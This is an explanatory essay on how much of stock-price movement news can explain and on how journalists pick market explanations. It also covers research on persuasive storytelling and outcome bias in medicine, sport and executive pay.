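Cutler and colleagues also took the 50 largest daily moves from 1946 to 1987 and looked for news that could have caused them. A few had an obvious cause, such as the outbreak of the Korean War, but on most of these days they found no particularly important news. The largest move was the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by more than 20%. According to a review by the San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, investors were no more worried about a recession than usual, and the economy suffered almost no ill effects afterwards. Prices partly recovered within days, again without economic news important enough to explain it.

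In *What Moves Stock Prices*, Cornell (2013) repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012, when far more financial news was available. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, Cornell found clear causes for a few moves, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the international rescue of banks in October 2008, but thought the mystery had "deepened" because the unexplained moves had grown.

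Fourteen of Cornell's 50 largest moves came on pairs of consecutive days, and in all but one pair the market reversed direction on the second day. This is odd if each move reflected a new view of companies' long-term prospects, since investors would have to change their minds and then change them back a day later. That can happen during a crisis, when one day's rescue plan can fail the next, but it is hard to believe it happened nearly every time.

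Surprise does not explain the list of the 50 largest moves very well either. The US government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 is not on it, presumably because investors had expected the takeover. But investors had also discussed a possible downgrade of US government debt for weeks before it happened in August 2011, and the next trading day is on the list.

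Neither study had an exact way to decide whether a piece of news was important enough to explain a market move. An investor might have seen more significance in a minor announcement than Cornell did 20 years later. The variance estimates do not depend on such judgements, and they also leave most of the movement unexplained.

### Single companies

The price of one company's shares is also hard to explain, even with news about that company. Roll (1988), in *R²*, tried to explain the returns of large American stocks using general economic influences, the returns of other companies in the same industry and news about the company itself. With hindsight, the average R² was still only about 0.35 for monthly returns and 0.20 for daily returns.

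Much of this involves explaining one price by other prices. If an oil company's shares fall along with those of its competitors, the industry's fall counts as an explanation, but that leaves open why the whole industry fell.

Roll also removed all the dates around news reports in the financial press, but R² hardly improved. If company news had caused most of the unexplained movement, the economy and the industry should have explained much more of the movement on the remaining days. Roll suggested that some traders might have been acting on private information, which would move prices without appearing in a newspaper.

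### More jumps than news

A daily comparison can match a price move with the wrong event, since an announcement at ten o'clock may be unrelated to a fall at three. Joulin and colleagues compared prices and news minute by minute. They defined a jump as a one-minute move more than four times the average over a two-hour period. A share that typically moves 0.05% in a minute would jump if it moved more than 0.2%, and most jumps defined this way would never appear in a market report.

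Over about seven months in 2005 and 2006, the researchers found 177,674 jumps in roughly 160 stocks, or seven to eight per stock per day. The companies had 6,443 news items in that time. Even if every item had caused a jump, news would explain less than 4% of the jumps. When the researchers doubled the threshold for a jump, the number fell by about 90%, but jumps still outnumbered news items.

Most news did not cause a jump either. In the two minutes after an item appeared, a jump was only about twice as likely as usual. Joulin and colleagues then considered news that affects many companies, such as a change in interest rates. Even when they assumed that such news was behind every occasion when many stocks jumped together, it accounted for at most 21% of jumps.

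### How a market can move itself

Joulin and colleagues suspected that most jumps come from the way shares trade. Exchanges keep an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at each cent above the current price. An order to buy 3,000 shares uses up three levels, so the price rises by 3 cents. If nervous sellers withdraw all but 100 shares at each level, the same order raises the price by 30 cents.

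The order book usually contains about one ten-thousandth of a company's shares, or less. Traders who post offers risk selling just before a large rise, so they tend to cancel their offers at any sign of trouble. If few offers are left, a small order can cause a jump. Consistent with this, Joulin and colleagues found that the largest price moves did not coincide with the largest trades.

The jump can then make other traders cancel their offers, which makes further jumps more likely. Researchers often describe this feedback with a Hawkes process, a type of model first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. If each movement sets off *n* more on average, and each of those sets off *n* more, the total number of movements is:

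1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

This holds when *n* is below 1. If *n* is 0.5, one initial movement leads to two in total, including itself. If *n* is 0.95, it leads to 20. In a market where *n* is close to 1, an ordinary order can therefore have a large effect.

Such a jump should look different from a response to surprising news. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) tested this with five years of data on 300 stocks. When a jump followed news, trading was fairly calm beforehand, and volatility then rose suddenly and faded quickly. Without news, volatility grew faster and faster before the jump and faded more slowly afterward. Views of YouTube videos behave similarly, spiking suddenly after an outside event and rising gradually when people share a video with each other.

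Joulin and colleagues measured how quickly the extra volatility after a price jump fades. It was roughly proportional to 1/t after jumps with news and 1/√t after other jumps, where t is the time since the jump. By the hundredth minute, it would fall to 1% of its first-minute level after a jump with news, but only to 10% after other jumps.

Marcaccioli and colleagues grouped price jumps that occurred close together and found that only 1,073 of 106,680 groups, or about 1%, began around the time of a news item about the company. The share of all price movements caused by news could be higher, because they excluded events that affected more than a tenth of the stocks, and companies release most of their major news when the market is closed.

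In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) studied 301 stocks from 2015 to 2022 and found a higher share: about 4.3% of 37,452 jumps happened within three minutes of a news item. They too left out some of the times when news matters most, including the start of the trading day and days with Federal Reserve announcements.

When Aubrun and colleagues sorted the jumps by shape instead, about half had more activity afterwards than before, as expected after a surprise. They argue that many of these were reactions to a jump in another stock. If one company's shares jump for no clear reason, traders may treat that as news and sell shares in similar companies, making those prices jump too. About 43% of the jumps occurred in the same minute as a jump in another stock.

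The shape can also make a jump caused by news look as if the market produced it, because traders often become more active before a scheduled announcement. The two patterns are clear on average, but they are not a reliable way to find the cause of a single jump.

### Jumps after central bank announcements

News explains more of the jumps in the whole market, where the ups and downs of individual companies partly cancel out. The St. Louis Fed's *What Causes “Jumps” in Stock Prices?* (2025) counted 638 jumps between January 2007 and April 2020 in a fund that tracks the Dow Jones Industrial Average, including 140 within 30 minutes of a Federal Reserve policy announcement.

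To judge how much of this could be coincidence, one needs to know how often jumps happen anyway. The period had about 3,300 trading days, each with 13 half-hours, so a half-hour picked at random would contain a jump at most 1.5% of the time. These are the figures for some of the announcements:

| Announcement | Number of announcements | Share with at least one jump within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
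| Federal Reserve policy decision | 114 | 57.9% |
| Minutes of Federal Reserve policy meetings | 103 | 15.5% |
| ISM survey of manufacturers | 159 | 7.5% |
| Langer survey of consumer comfort | 686 | 1.7% |

Coincidence can't explain the result for policy decisions, but it could easily explain the one for consumer comfort.

Nine types of announcement each had at least five jumps close to them in time, and their counts add up to 221, or 35% of all jumps. This sum may count a jump twice if two reports came out together. The St. Louis Fed attributes some of the other jumps to tensions with North Korea in 2017 and trouble in the money markets in 2019, but found no obvious cause for many others.

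### Reading company results with language models

Earlier studies might have had limited success partly because they measured news crudely. A company can report higher profits than analysts forecast and still disappoint investors with a cautious remark about next year. Language models can take such remarks into account.

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested three leading AI models on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025. The models read what executives said about the results on the conference call and predicted how the share price would react. The researchers ran the test live, so the models could not have seen the outcomes in their training data.

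The usual measure of news in an earnings announcement is the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's reported earnings per share and analysts' forecasts. UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves* says that it explains about 5% of same-day moves. Koijen has also given a figure of 8%, which includes what other research has added. The full comparison is:

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
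|---|---|
| Earnings surprise alone | About 5% |
| Best earlier methods | About 8% |
| Language model and earnings surprise | 11% to 16% |
| Best system after further optimisation | About 17% |

Koijen and Levy's slides also give 19% in brackets for the best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and their abstract rounds the result up to "close to 20%". Newer models may do better, and in July 2026 the researchers opened the test to anyone who wanted to enter a model.

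Even an R² of 0.17 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If share prices typically move by about 8 percentage points after results, predictions would still typically be wrong by about 7.3 points (8 × √(1 − 0.17)). A report that attributes all of such a move to a single reason usually claims more than the best models in this test could show.

The optimisation also produced readable written rules. One was to assume that investors already expect good results, so record profits and 20% growth usually leave the price about where it was. The same reasoning applies in the court verdict example. One method of optimisation cut the models' errors by about 30% in training, but mostly by making the models less optimistic in general. It did little to help them tell which companies' shares would rise more than others.

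Wang and colleagues found a lower figure for company filings from 2014 to 2023: the text explained 5.5% of the variance in returns on the first day investors could react, after allowing for overall market movement. The two results are not directly comparable, because these filings cover many kinds of event besides earnings, and the researchers used a simpler method and an older type of model.

The text explained a small part of the move, but that part was unusually informative about the company's future. It accounted for 28% of the relationship between that day's return and sales growth over the following year.

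### Causes that nobody recorded

A price can move for a reason that is missing from the researcher's data. On 24 September 2019, 248 of the stocks that Aubrun and colleagues studied jumped in the same minute, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. The researchers' news labels did not link the jumps to the announcement because it did not concern any particular company.

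Cutler and colleagues accepted that nobody can disprove that investors respond to news researchers never see. They doubted that such news explained much, because news important enough to move the whole market should leave some trace in official statistics or the press. Private information about a single company is easier to hide. But Joulin and colleagues point out that an investor with a valuable secret has good reason to trade gradually, to avoid revealing it through a sudden price jump.

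Investors can also change their minds without any news. Cutler and colleagues suggest that they may re-examine old information or hear a new argument about it. Many other investors treat the price as a guide to a share's value, so a few determined buyers can move it a long way. These are also causes of market moves, but a search for news on the day would not find them.

Wang and colleagues found that when a company filed a report, the part of the day's price move that the text did not explain generally neither continued nor reversed over the next week. That part may therefore have been a sound response to information their measure of the text had missed. On days without news, part of the move did reverse, which suggests that investors had overreacted. A brief change in the return they wanted for taking risks could have the same effect, however.

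## How do market explanations get chosen, and what do they do to investors?

In December 2003 the financial news service Bloomberg attributed a rise in US government bonds to the capture of Saddam Hussein, the former leader of Iraq, and half an hour later attributed a fall to the same event. The headline at 13:01 was "U.S. Treasuries Rise; Hussein Capture May Not Curb Terrorism". Bond prices then slipped, and the headline at 13:31 was "U.S. Treasuries Fall; Hussein Capture Boosts Allure of Risky Assets". Nassim Taleb tells the story in *The Black Swan*, in a passage quoted by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013). He places the headlines on the day of the capture, but that was a Saturday, so they probably appeared on Monday 15 December.

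Either headline could have been right. Investors who fear terrorism buy government bonds because they are safe, and investors who feel braver sell them to buy shares, so someone who knew only that American troops had caught Hussein could not have predicted whether bonds would rise or fall. Kahneman discusses the same headlines in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage reproduced on the blog ugong2san. He thought the capture was bound to be used to explain whatever the market did, because it was the biggest news of the day.

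Reporters explained share prices in the same way. In Fox News' *The Stock Market and Saddam Hussein*, Robert Folsom, who worked for a market-analysis firm, collected headlines from a single news agency. On Monday morning stocks were rising "on Hussein News", and by 4:59 p.m. they had closed "Sharply Lower Despite Hussein's Capture". According to the Sun Journal, the Dow had lost 0.2% and the S&P 500 0.6%. The newspaper attributed the fall to investors realising that the capture had little to do with American markets. It also mentioned Wal-Mart's cautious report on Christmas sales and the 3.4% drop in its shares.

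News of Saddam's capture may well have moved share prices in Asia, even if it could not explain every rise and fall in New York. Asian markets opened within hours of the announcement, and share indexes rose 3.2% in Tokyo and 2% in Seoul (Goto, 2003, *Limited market rally on Saddam capture*). Folsom's conclusion that the capture was irrelevant to the stock market therefore goes too far.

### How a reporter finds a reason

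Chao Deng, who wrote daily market stories for the website TheStreet.com, described the job in CJR's *Memoirs of a Markets Reporter* (2011). Deng had to hand in a story soon after trading closed, even if prices had changed direction minutes earlier. When the market swung widely, thousands of extra readers came looking for an explanation, whether or not anybody had a good one.

The investors and strategists whom Deng consulted were often improvising too. Some refused to discuss a single day's trading, and some portfolio managers changed their explanations during a phone call as shares changed direction. Strategists who could find no general reason sometimes talked about particular companies or industries instead. David Lefkowitz, a strategist at the bank UBS, told Deng that the opinions that become popular are "the ones that are working".

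Deng gives an example from August 2011. The Dow gained about 450 points in two days, and reporters credited hopes that Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would hint at more help for the economy in a speech that Friday. On Thursday shares fell, and the accepted reason was that these hopes were fading, although Bernanke had said nothing in between.

Deng thought it more likely that shares had rebounded after heavy selling earlier in the month and that some investors had then taken their profits. But this explanation was also made after the event. If shares had kept falling, a reporter could have written that the selling was continuing.

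Deng wanted reporters to keep offering explanations but to claim less. After a reader objected to the headline "Futures Gain on Obama Jobs Plan", Deng wished it had said that futures were gaining *ahead of* the president's speech. That wording would have been more accurate, though many readers would probably still have taken the speech as the cause.

### When newspapers admit they don't know

Newspapers leave large market moves unexplained more often than these stories suggest. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues studied next-day newspaper accounts of 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national markets. Trained readers sorted the accounts by reason into 17 categories, including one for moves with no known reason.

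In the United States, the researchers counted 1,179 jumps between 1900 and 2023, defined as rises or falls of at least 2.5%. The newspapers gave no identifiable reason for 17% of them. The unexplained share fell from about 35% to about 10% over roughly 90 years.

Smaller moves went unexplained more often. Between 1945 and 2019, 17.2% of accounts gave no reason for moves of 2% to 2.5%, compared with 9.6% for larger ones. In a small random sample of days without a jump, 43% gave none. That share is higher than Taleb's story suggests, but more than half of the accounts still gave a reason for an ordinary day.

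Newspapers could also disagree about why the market moved. On 26 December 2018, American shares rose by about 5%. The Wall Street Journal reported that investors were "scratching their heads", while the New York Times credited strong holiday sales. The Los Angeles Times offered three explanations, including news that an American delegation would travel to China.

### Are the stated reasons any good?

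Baker and colleagues checked the newspapers' reasons in several ways. Jumps that the papers attributed to monetary policy were much more common on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after, but not after elections or the release of economic statistics. This pattern is weaker evidence for the papers' explanations than it may seem, because a reporter who always named the biggest event on the calendar would also produce it.

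The researchers also looked at which industries' shares moved most. If hopes of a bank rescue lifted the market, bank shares should have risen more than others. If bad news about the Iraq war lowered it, shares in defence companies should have fallen less. Shares did tend to move as the newspapers' explanations implied. But reporters can see that bank shares have soared before they decide to write about a bank rescue.

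The timing of moves within the day is more convincing. For each jump since 1985, Baker and colleagues divided the time since the previous close into 26 intervals, most of them 15 minutes long, and worked out:

concentration = largest move in any interval ÷ sum of the moves in all intervals, ignoring their direction

This is 1 if the whole move happened in one interval, and 1/26 if the market moved equally in all 26. The researchers also scored how clear the reason for each jump was, based on whether readers agreed about it, how confident the journalist sounded, how easy the article was to classify and whether it gave a reason. When the reason was clearer, the move was usually more concentrated, as one would expect if a single announcement had caused it.

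The reasons newspapers gave for market jumps also helped predict how volatile markets would be afterwards, which reporters could not have known. Markets were calmer after jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps, even after the researchers accounted for the jump's size and direction and earlier volatility. A central bank's decision may calm markets by settling a question that had worried investors.

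Markets were more volatile in the five days after a jump with an unclear cause than after one with a clear cause, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for volatility before the jump. Causes are probably harder to find when markets are already volatile, and that volatility then continues for a while.

Baker and colleagues think that stock market jumps have become easier to explain because economic statistics have improved, information travels faster and financial journalists have become more professional. Journalists may also have become less willing to leave a move unexplained. The check on timing covers only the period since 1985, so it cannot settle this.

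A newspaper can also correctly identify the news that set off a market move even if that news wasn't important enough to justify the size of the move. The researchers did not test whether the size of jumps had come to reflect the news more closely, so their results are compatible with the finding that news explains less than half of the market's movement.

### Why a made-up story can beat the truth

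In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people find one explanation of past data more convincing than another if it fits the data better, meaning that it gives a higher probability to what actually happened.

Suppose an investment fund does worse than the market for two years and then better for three. If each year is a matter of luck, like a coin toss, the probability of this exact record is:

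0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 0.03

A salesperson says instead that the fund adopted a new strategy in year three. In this story, the fund had a 90% chance of losing in each of the first two years and a 90% chance of winning in each year since. The probability of the record is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The story fits about 19 times as well as luck does. It also raises the forecast chance of winning next year from 50% to 90%, which is what the salesperson wants.

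But the salesperson made up the story after seeing the record. If the fund had won twice and then lost three times, the salesperson's rivals could have blamed a new strategy in year three, and that story would have fitted just as well. To judge the evidence fairly, an investor has to allow for the stories people would have told about other records.

Suppose the fund's quality can change at most once. It may have been good throughout, bad throughout, or have switched in either direction at the start of year two, three, four or five. That makes ten possible stories. The salesperson's gives the actual record a probability of 0.59. Two others get one year wrong and give it 0.066 each, and the remaining seven add very little. If all ten were equally likely beforehand, the average is:

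(0.59 + 0.066 + 0.066 + 0.016) ÷ 10 = 0.074

This is only about 2.4 times the probability under luck. If people could tell a separate story for every possible record, there would be 32 stories, and the average probability would be 1/32, the same as under luck.

When people judge explanations by how well they fit the record, luck does poorly because it gives every possible record the same low probability. Anyone who knows the outcome can invent an explanation that fits better. People could therefore prefer causes to chance without disliking chance. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) point out that people often accept a wrong explanation because it fits better.

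A persuader can achieve only so much this way, because the accounts that fit the data best tend to change people's beliefs least. At the extreme, someone could say that the fund was certain to have this record whether or not its managers were skilled. This fits perfectly, but if it is true, people can learn nothing about the managers from the record. Competition pushes persuaders towards accounts of this kind, and their listeners learn little from the data.

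*Causal Persuasion* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, in which people give up a false story only when someone reveals evidence that refutes it, and never return to it. If someone always has something to gain from refuting the remaining false stories, people eventually reach the truth. That outcome seems less likely with daily market reports, because reporters usually replace yesterday's reason even though no one has refuted it.

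### Financial advisers who tailor their stories

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory of fit in an experiment with advisers and investors. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had stayed constant during each chief executive's tenure. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive.

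The adviser sent the investor a message giving the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor was accurate, others if the investor was optimistic, and others if the investor was pessimistic. Investors did not know which kind of adviser they had.

In one of Barron and Fries's examples, the new chief executive actually arrived in year six, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic could claim that the new chief executive arrived in year three, and so deserves credit for more of the good years, and that the chance of success rose from 33% to 72%. Only the 72% matters for the forecast, but the false date and the low figure for the predecessor make it more believable.

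Advisers did shape their stories in this way, and it worked. Investors with a biased adviser ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser wanted them to be accurate. This happened even when investors knew that their adviser had no information they lacked.

Barron and Fries also varied how well the stories fitted the data, and investors were less likely to believe stories that fitted worse. When investors had to choose between the truth and an adviser's story, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. Competition helped somewhat, because advisers who knew that a rival story fitted the data well made their own stories fit better and exaggerated less.

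The researchers tried three changes to the experiment that might have protected investors. None of them brought the average investor closer to the truth.

If both stories had been written before the ten years began, investors would have been right to put more trust in the one that fitted better. They went wrong by giving too little weight to the possibility that someone had written the story to match the results. In the experiment they knew that an adviser was trying to influence them, but it is harder to be on guard against a reporter who has no such motive and has only looked for a reason that fits.

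### Old news as a reason to buy

An explanation of a past price change can affect what people expect the price to do next. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Andreassen reported that people who saw only a share's price changes tended to expect them to reverse, while those who also read news explaining the changes were more likely to expect them to continue.

Johnson and Tuckett (2018), in *Asymmetric Use of Information About Past and Future*, tested how people use news that the market has already had time to absorb. They analysed predictions from 185 Americans, about half of whom owned financial assets. Participants read about an imaginary company, saw its share price and predicted the price in a day, two weeks and a year. Then they learned that analysts had released good or bad news about its sales an hour *before* that price, and predicted again. These were the average changes they expected:

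| News | After one day | After two weeks | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | +1.7% | +4.3% | +8.7% |
| Good | +6.0% | +10.3% | +16.1% |
| Bad | −2.8% | −4.5% | −5.9% |

Real share prices tend to drift a little further after a company reports surprising results, but only by perhaps 2%, and the drift later reverses. Participants expected the effect to keep growing for a year. They expected larger gains when good news was a forecast than when it concerned past sales, but made no such distinction for bad news. Johnson and Tuckett take this as a sign that people treat a company's fortunes like a story and try to guess the ending.

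Participants may have doubted that the market could absorb the news within an hour. *Mental Models of the Stock Market* (Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart, 2024) asked people to compare two situations in which the news was already four weeks old. In one example, Nike had either kept an existing supplier partnership, as expected, or secured a new one that would cut its costs. People said in which situation they would expect a higher return on Nike shares over the next 12 months.

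Good news about a company's profits should raise its share price but not the return for someone who buys afterwards. Suppose investors want a 10% return and expect a share to be worth $110 in a year, so they pay $100 today. Good news then raises the expected value to $132. If the price jumps to $120, someone who buys four weeks later still expects to make about 10%.

Most people did not reason like this:

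| Group | Share who expected higher returns after old good news, or lower returns after old bad news |
|---|---|
| General public | 50% to 80%, depending on the situation |
| Private investors and financial advisers | About 75% |
| Professional fund managers | 51% |
| Academic experts | At most about 30% |

When asked to explain their answers, members of the public, private investors and financial advisers mostly talked about sales, costs and profit margins, as did about a third of the fund managers. This is different from betting that the market reacts too slowly, which would have been a respectable reason for their answers.

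Andre and colleagues then tried to find out what people were missing. Explaining why prices adjust to expected profits reduced the share of people who expected higher returns after good news by 17 percentage points. By contrast, telling American households to assume that the price already fully reflected the news made no significant difference. Reminding them that other investors would have traded on the news had little effect, even though they agreed that the price would have changed. Explaining how to calculate a return didn't help much either.

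A market report can therefore mislead investors even when its explanation is correct. If Nike's shares rose because of a deal with a supplier, a reader may take the deal as a reason to buy, although the higher price already reflects it. In a German survey, people who reasoned this way were also more likely to expect past stock market gains to continue. That is only a correlation, but it fits Andreassen's finding.

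### Columnists who move the market

If explanations change what investors expect, they might also move prices. This is hard to test because journalists respond to the market and may also influence it. In *Journalists and the Stock Market*, Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2011) got around this problem by studying who wrote "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal column, from 1970 to 2007.

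The newspaper's columnists took turns, often on a regular timetable. For much of the second half of 1972, for instance, Hillery wrote from Monday to Thursday and Rosenberg wrote on Fridays. Since the timetable had nothing to do with the day's news, the researchers could compare the market's returns under different columnists, after allowing for the day of the week and other influences.

The Dow tended to do slightly better when some of the 25 columnists were writing and slightly worse when others were. Adding the columnists' names to the analysis increased the share of variance explained by about 35%, but from a small base, because daily returns are so hard to predict. The typical effect was a few hundredths of a percentage point, on an index that typically moved by about 1% a day.

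Adding 25 columnists' names to an analysis of roughly 9,500 days would also explain slightly more of the variance by luck alone. Dougal and colleagues therefore tested whether the columnists as a group made more difference than chance would produce, and found that they did. The result was weaker but still held when they used only past timetables to predict who would write, so editors probably did not produce the pattern by choosing particular writers after a bad day.

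Some columnists seemed to strengthen the market's latest movement and others to dampen it. Dougal and colleagues found larger effects after big rises and falls, when readers may be most eager for an explanation. But they identified the overall effect of the writer, which could have come from the writer's tone or choice of facts rather than the reasons given for the movement.

### Do reassuring explanations win?

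There is good evidence that people choose market explanations by how well they fit the data, since investors' beliefs changed when Barron and Fries changed the fit. There is much less direct evidence that people choose explanations for comfort, or for hope, as in Eliaz and Spiegler's model. Lefkowitz told Deng that an explanation "makes everyone feel a little more secure", and Deng did have more readers when the market was volatile. But people with savings at stake have practical reasons to read the news on such days, and nobody measured whether they felt better afterwards.

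Newspapers may choose some explanations because they are comforting. Since 1980, American papers have attributed 47% of large market rises to government or central bank policy, but only 22% of large falls. Perhaps journalists like to believe that the authorities can rescue the market and are slower to blame them when it falls. Baker and colleagues say they cannot rule out this kind of bias.

They think it more likely that the authorities really do cause more rises than falls, because authorities tend to step in when the market is in trouble. Large rises that newspapers attributed to monetary policy or government spending were about five times as likely after the market had dropped by 20% over three months. Journalists also attributed more large falls than rises to some kinds of policy, with about twice as many for military action and somewhat more for regulation.

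## How is luck explained in sport, business and politics?

Researchers have looked for cases where they can separate luck from skill, to see whether people judge the lucky and the unlucky differently. A football that hits a goalpost is one such case, because a few centimetres decide whether it bounces into the net or back into play. It is harder to tell how much credit a central bank deserves when share prices jump.

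### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

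The physician had made the same decision in both cases, and it was reasonable even in the case where the patient died. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years of life, compared with 10 without it.

Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by giving each of 692 people only one version. In some versions, the patient made the decision:

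| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, but the two groups of participants had different ideas about how to judge a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, most people said yes, and only 44 said no. Those 44 contradicted their own view by still rating successes higher, at 1.71 compared with 0.96, while the people who said yes were being consistent when they did the same.

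The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to confirm that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems to people.

### When a result is evidence of skill

People have good reason to judge by results, because they usually can't observe skill directly and a bad result is some evidence of low skill. Suppose half of all surgeons lose 4% of their patients and the other half lose 12%. A death is three times as likely with one of the worse surgeons, so if a surgeon's patient dies, the probability that the surgeon is in the worse group rises from 50% to 75%. If the patient survives, it falls only to 48%. Someone who reacts more strongly to a death than to a success may therefore be reasoning correctly.

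Baron and Hershey accepted that when people know only the result, they can reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision. To show that judging a decision by its result is a mistake, a researcher has to make sure that the result reveals nothing new about the person who made the decision.

In a later experiment, 29 participants were told that hospital staff performed the operation, not the physician who had recommended it, and that the physician knew nothing that the participants didn't. The analysis left out ratings from anyone who thought outcomes should count. Better outcomes still raised the ratings, but by only 2.9 points on average, on a scale from −30 to 30.

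In another experiment, a man could take $200 or gamble on a fair roulette wheel for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. When he gambled, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The usual defence of judging decisions by their results, that results can reveal hidden skill, does not apply to a roulette wheel.

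### Shots that hit the post

Professionals with a lot at stake might be more careful than students. Gauriot and Page (2019) tested this in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, using football shots that hit the post or crossbar. According to their article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players who scored and those who did not.

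Scorers still received much higher ratings from sports journalists, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), a lucky goal helped most if it was critical to the result or the player was up and coming. We would expect this if coaches treated the goal as evidence of ability, since they have less other evidence about a new player.

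The journalists' ratings are not necessarily mistaken, because a journalist may be grading what a player contributed to the match, and a lucky goal contributes as much as a brilliant one. Team selection is better evidence of a mistake because it concerns the next match. The coach can see that the ball hit the post, and so should learn almost nothing more about the player from a goal than from a near miss. Gauriot and Page also found that neither better play after the goal nor better expected performance in the next match explained the extra playing time. A coach might still pick the scorer to please the supporters, without misjudging anyone's skill.

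### Narrow defeats in basketball

A coach can learn something about a team from a 20-point loss, but little more from a one-point loss than from a one-point win. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) uses this to test professional basketball coaches. If coaches learn only from how well the team played, they should change their starting players about equally often after narrow wins and narrow losses.

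In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price describes data from more than 20,000 NBA games, in which coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

The researchers also looked at the opponents' free throws, which a coach can hardly affect. A team takes about 25 free throws per game and makes 75% of them, so by chance alone the difference between two teams' free-throw scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is enough to decide a close game. On 24 February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. Detroit lost by six points, but would have won by four or five if both teams had made their usual 75%.

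Coaches responded to this luck too. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, a coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. Betting markets had not predicted which team would be luckier, so the coaches were probably not reacting to a weakness that other people could see.

The objection that results reveal skill largely doesn't apply to this design, because the coaches knew the score and had watched the game. But they may have changed their line-ups for reasons other than a poor opinion of their players. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?*, found that luck affects whether managers are dismissed, and that bad luck matters most when they are already under pressure. So a coach may change a good line-up to satisfy an employer who judges by results.

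The changes seem to hurt teams. In the researchers' model, each team loses about one more game per season because of them, according to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

### Chief executives and the price of oil

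An oil company makes more money when the price of oil rises, whoever runs it. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) used oil prices and other influences beyond a chief executive's control to separate profits due to luck from other profits. They found that chief executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of profit due to luck as for any other dollar of profit.

Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, studied 78 American oil and gas companies over 24 years. A 10% rise in oil prices went with a 2% rise in executives' pay. The Ford School of Public Policy reports that the same rise in oil prices increased the companies' value by 9.9%, so executives' pay grew much less than shareholders' wealth.

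Boards cannot easily defend these rewards by saying that skill is hard to see, because anyone can look up the price of oil and allow for it. Even so, boards may reward luck without mistaking it for skill. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that many chief executives had gained control over how their pay was set and were paying themselves more when money was plentiful. They found less pay for luck at better-governed companies, which supports this view. Another possibility is that rival companies offer oil executives more when prices are high, so a board has to pay more to keep them.

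### Credit for the leader

In 1985 James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich described what they called the romance of leadership, a tendency to see leaders as the main cause of what happens to an organisation. In their experiments, people who read about a company gave its leader more of the credit or blame when its results were extremely good or bad than when they were ordinary.

This could be a mistake, since extreme results usually involve more luck than ordinary ones. But an unusually good or bad leader can also produce extreme results, and the participants had no independent way to judge the leader, so the objection still applies to this study. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) provides more direct evidence from experiments in which people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

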